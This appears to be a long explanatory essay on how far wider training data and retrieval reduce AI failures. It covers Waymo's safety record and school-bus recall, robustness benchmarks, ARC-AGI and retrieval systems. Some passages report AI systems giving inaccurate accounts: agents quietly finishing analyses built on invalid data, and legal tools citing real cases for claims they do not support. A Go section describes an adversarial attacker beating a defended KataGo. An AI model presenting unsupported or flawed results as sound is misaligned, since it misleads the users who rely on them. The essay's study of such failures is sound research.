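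Waymo's cars also have detailed maps, so they don't have to work out every lane and traffic light from scratch. Waymo planned to map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel before launching in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). To test its software in simulation, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. When a car on the road encounters a confusing situation, it can send a question to a remote human agent.

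The bets look more alike once nobody is in the driver's seat. Tesla began its driverless Cybercab service in a single city, Austin. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports.

### The safety record in 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026 they were:

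| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The company did these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator and a method from peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

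It is less clear how far the result extends. The figures cover ordinary streets in five areas without much snow, and they exclude freeways. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, which makes the comparison right for judging the effect on today's roads but a lenient one for judging skill. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three deaths.

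Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, although nearly half the miles the company now drives carry no passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Growth this fast suggests that a new city needs less work than the first ones did, but the number of cities doesn't measure how much mapping, testing and new data each one took. In Denver, one of the new cities, the cars will meet far more snow than the safety figures cover.

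The evidence on Tesla is harder to interpret. Motorhead quotes Tesla's claim that cars using Full Self-Driving have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, but a person supervises those cars, so the figure reflects the software and the person together. Off-highway crashes in which an airbag deployed rose 186 percent in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. Motorhead argues that crashes are growing faster than miles driven. Part of the reason may be that the share of miles driven on city streets, which are harder than highways, rose from 36 to 42 percent. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal filings record Tesla's driver assistance as engaged in three more fatal crashes, but this doesn't establish that the software caused them.

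The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla started the service on 3 September with "a small number" of cars, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened while the cars were operating without a driver, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, and both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. We can't tell whether the Cybercab is safer than a human driver without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

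### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out the traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Mijares Torres reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025).

The cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they got through 7,000 dark signals this way. But a car would occasionally ask a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the answers came late.

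Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet normally meets ten dark signals a day and its cars ask the agents about one in twenty. The agents then get one question every two days, but on a day with 7,000 dark signals they get 350. The builders had foreseen a car meeting a dark signal but had not prepared for so many cars doing so at once. As with NELL, a second check helps much less when one cause produces all the problems together.

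Waymo first told the cars to pull over and park, then sent them back to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, the lasting fix was an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts. The update is closer to adding a fact than to collecting more examples of dark traffic lights.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 Waymo cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

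1. The software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way.
4. The car then moved off to clear the way, past the stop arm.

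The cars were meant to stop for school buses and to keep out of their way, and an improvement elsewhere in the program brought these two aims into conflict, so this wasn't a missing case either. A group in the DARPA trials of 1998 had warned of this kind of problem, in which new knowledge forces builders to revise the old. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo changed a rule in every affected car so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. Waymo believed that the change made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

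The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Unlike MYCIN with the cholera patient, the car flagged a case it might get wrong, but the remote agent gave it the wrong answer. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus.

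More data became a prominent part of the remedy only after the rule and the human fallback had proved insufficient. Waymo worked with the Austin school district to record buses with different light patterns in different conditions. The district had asked for a simpler measure, keeping the cars off the roads when pupils ride the buses, but Waymo declined. Koopman, a safety researcher, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company was choosing to keep putting children in avoidable danger while its fixes failed.

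In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had found came after the November 2025 update (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The lack of citations may mean that the later work succeeded, though a car can break the law without getting one.

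Waymo's excellent safety record is compatible with its trouble with school buses. None of the incidents in the recall report involved a collision, so the crash rates don't include them. The rates also combine all versions of the software, so a fault introduced in one release can be lost in the average.

### Limited areas and a safe place to stop

The Verge (2026) quotes Wendy Ju, who studies how people and robots interact, on the difficulty of designing for events without "some understanding of all the things that might happen". Waymo launched a useful service without that understanding, partly by restricting its cars to areas it has mapped, which reduces what can happen. A stricter version of this restriction made R1 succeed with computer orders. Lidar lets Waymo's cars avoid many things they can't identify. If a car still can't handle a situation, it can usually stop and request help, so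 gaps in its training cause delays more often than injuries. When engineers find a fault, they can change every car in the fleet within two weeks.

Much of this depends on streets where a stopped car is a nuisance rather than a serious danger. On a freeway, a car that stops in its lane to wait for an answer may be in more danger than one that keeps going. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare its record there with human drivers'.

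## Tests of whether wider training data removed failures or moved them

Waymo's crash record mostly covers situations that its cars encounter every day. Researchers can deliberately test image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs on unfamiliar cases by changing the photographs, the rules or the opponent. These experiments give more direct evidence of whether wider training data helps with cases outside that data.

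### New photographs of familiar objects

Researchers built ImageNetV2, a second test for image classifiers, by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both, but most classifiers do much worse on the new photographs. More accurate classifiers tend to score higher on both tests, so a higher score on the second doesn't show that a model handles change better.

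Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two, called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the ordinary and shifted tests. β is the expected accuracy on the shifted test of a standard model with the same acc₁, estimated from 78 standard models. Suppose that standard models scoring 75 percent on ImageNet typically score 63 on ImageNetV2, and those scoring 80 typically score 69. A new model that scores 80 and 69 then has an effective robustness of zero, although it beats the 75-percent models on both tests. One that scores 75 and 69 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

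Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of them designed to withstand disturbances such as noise, blur or deliberately misleading changes to pixels. Many of the 86 did withstand them, but this hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for the misleading pixels. The builders had mostly fixed only the cases they trained for.

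Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small. A model trained on a billion Instagram photographs had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and one trained on the 300 million Google photographs that had improved four tasks in 2017 had an effective robustness of −0.2. In one of the better cases, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

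Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet training set. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same. Miller and colleagues got a similar result in 2021. More photographs from the same mix therefore improve a model's performance on new photographs only as much as the gain in its ordinary accuracy predicts.

### Why CLIP lost less accuracy

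CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. It also did unusually well on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects at odd angles and against random backgrounds. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

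Researchers first recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs with captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with category labels. The CLIP model was no more robust than the classifier, so learning from captions was not the cause of the original CLIP's greater robustness.

Next they took 15 million photographs from Flickr, a more varied set, and trained a network on the pictures alone. They then taught it categories with labels found by searching the captions for category names, without a language model. The network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 37.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts or the training objective also made little difference. Earlier experiments with smaller training sets had ruled out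 size alone, which left the mix of photographs as the main cause of the robustness.

CLIP's result on ImageNetV2 is the best evidence in this history that wider training data helps with more than the cases it adds. Nobody chose CLIP's training data to address ImageNetV2's difficulties, yet the model's accuracy dropped about half as much as usual. Failures became rarer, but CLIP still lost accuracy on photographs that people find no harder than ImageNet's.

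But these tests are "shifted" only relative to ImageNet, and CLIP may have seen similar images in training. Two of the other tests consist of sketches and artworks, and a web collection of 400 million pictures presumably contains plenty of both, so a good score on those tests may just mean that CLIP's training covered them. A good score on ObjectNet is harder to explain this way, because its makers asked people to photograph objects in unusual positions.

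ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A test made of one model's mistakes therefore exaggerates both how brittle models are and how fast they improve.

### Ciphers that few people use

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Anyone who can undo a shift of one place and a shift of three can also undo a shift of two. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 could not, and that its accuracy followed how often people write about each version of a task:

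| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

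The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When two versions of a task were about equally common, as with sorting numbers in ascending or descending order, GPT-4 performed similarly on both, scoring 82 and 80 percent.

The probability of the answer mattered too. On one cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13 percent when they were unlikely strings of words. Its mistakes could be fluent, as when it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from a sentence about something that was not exactly planned.

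OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* that o1 had closed most of these gaps. It formed words from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters, the rare version of the task, with 99.9 percent.

The problem was smaller but persisted in harder cases. o1's accuracy on ciphers fell from 92 percent for the most likely messages to 47 percent for the least likely. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 also sorted the words less accurately in reverse order than in alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues needed these harder lists because a test on which a model scores nearly 100 percent can hide such differences.

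As with DeepSeek-R1 and letter counting, o1 probably improved because it works step by step, not because OpenAI had found many more examples of second-letter acronyms. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) provides some support from older models. It used better prompts rather than more training data, and the gains on ciphers were larger for the less common shifts, likely in part because the prompts explained what to do after reaching the end of the alphabet.

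### Familiar problems with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made 11 tasks unfamiliar by changing a rule. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 36 is 61. In base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten, it is 62. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one, a guitar with altered tuning, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped.

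A model could fail an altered task because it didn't understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question about the rule itself. For base nine, they asked for the whole number after a given one. GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, which suggests they had learned something general, but they consistently did worse on them than on the ordinary versions.

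Some small models still had this weakness in 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose rules contradicted what they had learned. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent. Such a test is fair only if the instructions make clear that the usual rule no longer applies. The result is also weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

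### Kiwis, inflation and a disputed result

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, took 100 primary-school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark and created 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

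Changing the names and numbers in math word problems barely affected GPT-4o, which scored about 95 percent either way. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered its score from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

One of their smaller experiments bears more directly on coverage. They made the problems harder by adding one or two clauses that did affect the answer, then trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one such clause. It got slightly better at problems with one added clause and worse at those with two, so the extra training had moved its failures. Without that training, o1-preview scored 95.4 percent with one added clause and 94.0 percent with two.

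Later work weakened the general conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models on the versions with new names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, they found that four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Only two models showed changes for which they found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. They did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant clauses.

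*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, retested how much irrelevant clauses lower models' scores on math problems. The original problems with these clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. On the full set, scores dropped about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of 945 problems. On those, scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and even GPT-4o.

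If the filtering was fair, much of the original failure was not a failure of reasoning, since a person might also wonder why a problem mentions small kiwis if they don't matter. But the filter may have been too strict. It removed a clause about last month's sale price, which most people would ignore when working out today's bill. Some of the original mistakes are also hard to excuse. One problem gave current prices, asked what a customer should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10 percent lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90.

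Strong models now largely avoid this failure on arithmetic at this level. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems, and irrelevant material caused only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to collapse. The stronger models also handled changes of wording and layout well.

Results on harder mathematics are more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the presentation of problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For some open models, including Qwen3, accuracy fell to zero on certain changes, although all the models did fairly well when only the wording changed. Ramanujan Machine, a project on computer-assisted mathematics, also reports that leading models withstand changes to symbolic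 mathematics problems.

Leading models can still fail when a problem is changed in carefully chosen ways. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of lower accuracy on olympiad-style problems after changes that leave the answer the same, including some that exploit unstated mathematical conventions. Because the examples were selected, they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. A change that takes an expert to devise is also much further from ordinary use than an added detail about a few small kiwis.

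### Go programs and a patient opponent

Go programs play far better than any person, and they can generate as many practice games as their builders can afford. This makes Go a good test of whether wide coverage is enough to remove every serious weakness. Researchers trained an opposing program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found odd strategies that reliably beat KataGo but would not work against a competent human player.

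The obvious remedy is to add the lost positions to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including training against the attack and replacing the type of neural network. A defended program resisted the original attack. The researchers then trained the attacker further, with 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence. The attacker won again with a slight variation on its old strategy.

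This is the clearest case of a failure that moved, and the new failure was similar to the old one. The defended program had learned to handle the attack it had seen without learning whatever general point a human player understands.

The test is much harsher than ordinary play because an attacker can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, which a typical opponent would rarely find. So a program whose failures are very rare can still lose nearly every game to someone who knows how to trigger them. This hardly matters to a hobbyist who wants a strong opponent, but average performance is a poor guide to how well a program will guard money or a computer network, because attackers choose the situations it faces.

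### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar puzzles

Another approach is to give a system puzzles that its training can't have covered. François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need very little knowledge about the world, so a bigger store of facts should not help much.

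According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), leading models now score close to humans on the first version of ARC-AGI, though with an estimated 20 to 40 times the effort a person needs. They did much worse on the harder ARC-AGI-2, but that gap has been closing. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that single models' scores have sometimes nearly doubled from one release to the next.

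ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with interactive ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), by the organisation behind the tests, describes plans for hundreds of new environments in which a player must explore, plan, remember and discover the goal. When the test came out on 25 March 2026, the leading models scored 0.51 percent and people scored 100, according to *Tycho* (2026). In the original test conditions, the best verified score for a model released up to June was 1.52 percent.

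On 29 July, Tycho became the first system to score 100 on the public set, the games that anyone can download, using Claude Opus 5 at a cost of about $3,000. Tycho is a harness, software around a model that organises what the model sees and does. It has the model write a program that simulates the game, so that the model can check its guesses about the rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), another harness, which divides the work among several copies of a model, had already solved all three games that were public before the launch.

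A perfect score on public games is weaker evidence than it sounds, because builders can study the games and adjust their harness. One entry used routes that its system had found over repeated attempts. The verified scores and Tycho's also come from different models, so the jump from about 1 to 100 doesn't measure the effect of the harness. A test of brittleness should run the same system on games that its builders have never seen.

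The ARC Prize team has argued that reasoning models improve most in subjects that their training already covers well. On this view, a developer could raise ARC scores by training a model on many similar puzzles without making it better at unfamiliar ones. The low scores each time the format changed fit this view. But leading developers disclose little about their training, so it is hard to tell whether higher scores come from practice on similar puzzles or from a general improvement.

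The success of harnesses also complicates the argument, because a harness doesn't add to what the model learned in training. If harnesses help on unseen games too, part of what the models lacked was a good way to explore and keep track of what they found, rather than broader training data.

The series can't show on its own that brittleness never declines, because its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they replace a version once models get good at it. As long as they can find such tasks, they will have a new failing score to report. A better measure is how hard the tasks are to find and how long models take to get good at each version. Models took years to get good at the first version, but only about four months to get good at the public games of the third.

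### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

All these tests mainly measure whether a system gets a case right. McCarthy also complained that expert systems usually didn't recognise cases they couldn't handle, and an ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure whether a system can do that.

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer, nothing for admitted ignorance, and deducts k points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

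p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With k = 1, it should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. Setting k = 9 gives Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 90 percent.

Subtracting k points for each wrong answer can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another gets 60 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 35. The first has the higher accuracy, but with k = 1 it scores 40 points and the second scores 55.

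Such scores can also mislead. A model that gets 40 questions right and 60 wrong scores −20, so a useless model that declines every question would beat it. Reporting two other figures helps: accuracy, and the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly that it got wrong instead of declining. In the example above, that share is 100 percent for the first model and 12.5 percent for the second.

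On altered AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52 percent and GPT-5.4's by 3 percent. Most of Claude's drop came from refusals to answer rather than mistaken reasoning, so the figure overstates how brittle its reasoning was. Refusals are failures that a user can see, but they don't necessarily show that the model knows its limits, since it may refuse strangely formatted text for other reasons.

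Many failures of newer models are less visible. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested AI agents on multi-step scientific tasks, then added faults to the tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 96.4 percent on the ordinary tasks but about 65 percent when a task contained an invalid premise. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the ordinary tasks, but its accuracy fell more when faults were added.

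When the fault was in the data or the statistical evidence, each of the eight models lost between 34 and 53 points of accuracy, but their progress through the steps of the task fell by less than 4 points. They mostly kept working, much as MYCIN went on to recommend an antibiotic for the cholera patient. Some of this may come from a tendency to accept the data provided rather than from a lack of knowledge, because people usually want an assistant to use the data they provide. The user still gets a finished analysis with no sign that it rests on bad evidence.

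The number of tokens a model uses may be a better sign that a case is unfamiliar than whether its answer is wrong. In the cipher experiments, o1 used more tokens on unlikely messages than on likely ones, and for some tasks it used far more on the rare version even when it got nearly everything right. A developer could use token counts to flag unfamiliar cases, although a high count may also just mean that a problem is hard.

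## 2020 to 2026: retrieval and knowledge graphs bring back explicit knowledge stores

A model that never learned a fact can still answer correctly if it can look the fact up. When someone asks a question, retrieval augmentation fetches documents or database entries and gives them to the model with the question. This brings back the explicit store of knowledge that MYCIN and Cyc had, though the store now usually holds ordinary text instead of rules or logic.

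Looking up rare facts is much more efficient than memorising them. The trend Kandpal and colleagues found implied that a model would need an impossible number of parameters to match people on the rarest trivia, whereas adding a page to a store takes almost no resources. People can also correct the page when the fact changes, and the system can show which page it used.

### How retrieval augmentation works

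Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its usual name, RAG. Their store was Wikipedia, and the system works like this:

1. Split the articles into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all.
2. Use a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what it is about.
3. When a question arrives, turn it into a vector of the same length.
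4. Score each passage by its dot product with the question: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. In practice, a shortcut finds the highest scores without checking every passage.
5. Give the best five or ten passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

The probability of an answer is

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and z is a retrieved passage. The weight p(z|x) is proportional to e raised to the passage's dot product, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model gives answer y after reading passage z. Suppose someone asks where a little-known painter was born, and the answer is Lucca:

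| Passage | Dot product | Weight | Probability of "Lucca" | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of the painter | 2 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Biography of her teacher | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Review of an exhibition | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Lucca's total is 0.66. If the painter's biography is missing from the store, the weights of the other two passages rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and Lucca's total falls to 0.17. The teacher was born in Pisa, and if the model gives "Pisa" a probability of 0.7 after reading the teacher's biography, Pisa gets at least 0.51 and becomes the answer. The weights add up to 1 however poor the passages are, so they can't be used to detect that the right one is missing. Most later systems put the best passages into a single prompt instead of combining separate answers, but they can fail in the same way.

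This system correctly answered 44.5 percent of a set of general-knowledge questions using a language model with 400 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters and no knowledge store got 34.5 percent right.

Lewis and colleagues also tested how easily they could update the system, using 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. When asked who held each position, the system named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When the Wikipedia version and the year didn't match, accuracy was only 4 to 12 percent. Replacing the knowledge store updated the answers without retraining, which makes it a simple remedy for distribution shift when the facts change but the questions stay the same.

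### When looking things up makes answers worse

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, such as who directed a particular film. They used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. A version of GPT-3 answered every question twice, once from memory and once with the single best paragraph that a search found:

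| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by seven points overall, mostly through gains on little-known subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better with retrieval than GPT-3 did without it. On well-known subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

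Retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 10 percent of cases. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in only 14 percent of those cases, compared with 88 percent of the cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer. Unhelpful paragraphs evidently led GPT-3 to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system search only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version scored 46.5 percent, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Always choosing correctly between the two answers in the table would have scored 51 percent. Popularity is a rough guide because it doesn't show whether the model remembers a particular fact or whether the retrieved paragraph is useful. The right threshold also depends on the model, and larger models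 did best when they searched less often.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and repeat what they learned in training when the retrieved text contradicts it. This is harmful when the text is a correction but helpful when the text is wrong, so always preferring one over the other won't work. The model needs information about which is more reliable, such as a date or the source's reputation.

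### Errors in commercial legal research tools

Law looks like an ideal use for retrieval, because publishers already have huge databases of cases and lawyers need citations anyway. Some providers advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations or giving "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three tools on 202 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

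| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete or refused | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Did not find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |

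An answer could have several causes, so the percentages don't add up to 100. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a knowledge store. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates probably overstate how often lawyers met errors in ordinary use. The tests date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards.

The causes of the errors are more informative than their rates. Lexis+ AI's search failed when it was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", and it relied on a source about moral turpitude, which sounds similar but is unrelated. Ask Practical Law AI described an abortion standard as current law even though all three articles it cited discussed the decision that had overturned it. Adding more documents would not have prevented this second error, because the search had already found articles containing the correction.

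Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law. No state court can do that, and a lawyer would notice the error immediately. According to the coverage argument, specialists fall back on this kind of general knowledge. GPT-4, which the tool appears to have used, could probably have explained the hierarchy of courts if asked, so the model may have contained the knowledge but not applied it.

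Retrieval reduced errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to spot. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but when a tool cites a real case for the opposite of what the court held, the lawyer has to read the case to find the error. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real opinion by another judge.

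### "Who likes apples?"

Most retrieval systems represent a passage as one vector of fixed length, and this limits what they can find. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if a system can retrieve every possible set of k documents out of n, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

- C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.
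- d is the length of the vectors.
- 2γ is the gap in score that the system needs between the wanted documents and all the others.

Each set of documents needs its own question vector. For any two different sets, one question must score some document A above some document B, and the other must score B above A, each by at least 2γ. The two question vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of vectors fit in d dimensions at that spacing.

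With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, d has to be at least 12 to retrieve every pair, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web search typically uses vectors with fewer than 1,000 numbers. Users don't need every possible set, but they might ask for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand, which may have little else in common. Developers can't list all such combinations in advance.

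Weller and colleagues then built a simple test with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. Leading vector models struggled to place even 20 percent of the correct answers in their top 100 results. Training one model on similar examples raised the share it placed in its top 10 only from almost zero to at most 2.8 percent.

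The theorem doesn't explain all of this. In a smaller version with only 46 descriptions, the best model still got less than 60 percent of the correct people into its top two. Yet when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 numbers per vector were enough, and the models they tested used at least 1,024. The models must have some other weakness in how they turn text into vectors.

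Other retrieval methods have different weaknesses. Keyword search was nearly perfect on the original test, but its score on the small version fell by 89 percent when the descriptions used synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read all 46 descriptions at once, but no model can read the whole web for every question. Many systems therefore use a fast method to pick candidates and a slower model to reorder them, though the slower model can't recover a document that the fast method missed.

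### GraphRAG

For some questions, such as "What are the main themes in these documents?", no single passage contains the answer. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, developed GraphRAG at Microsoft to deal with them. It builds a knowledge graph from the documents:

1. A language model reads the text in chunks and lists the entities and relations in each. From a made-up news item about a chip company, it extracts the entities NeoChip and Quantum Systems, and the relation that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until its shares began trading.
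2. A program merges repeated entities and relations into one graph.
3. An algorithm divides the graph into groups of closely connected entities, and divides those into smaller groups.
4. The language model writes a summary of each group, starting with the smallest.
5. When a question arrives, the model drafts partial answers from batches of summaries, scores how helpful each one is, and combines the best into a final answer.

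NELL had spent months extracting facts by matching text patterns. GraphRAG's language model indexed a million tokens of podcast transcripts in under five hours.

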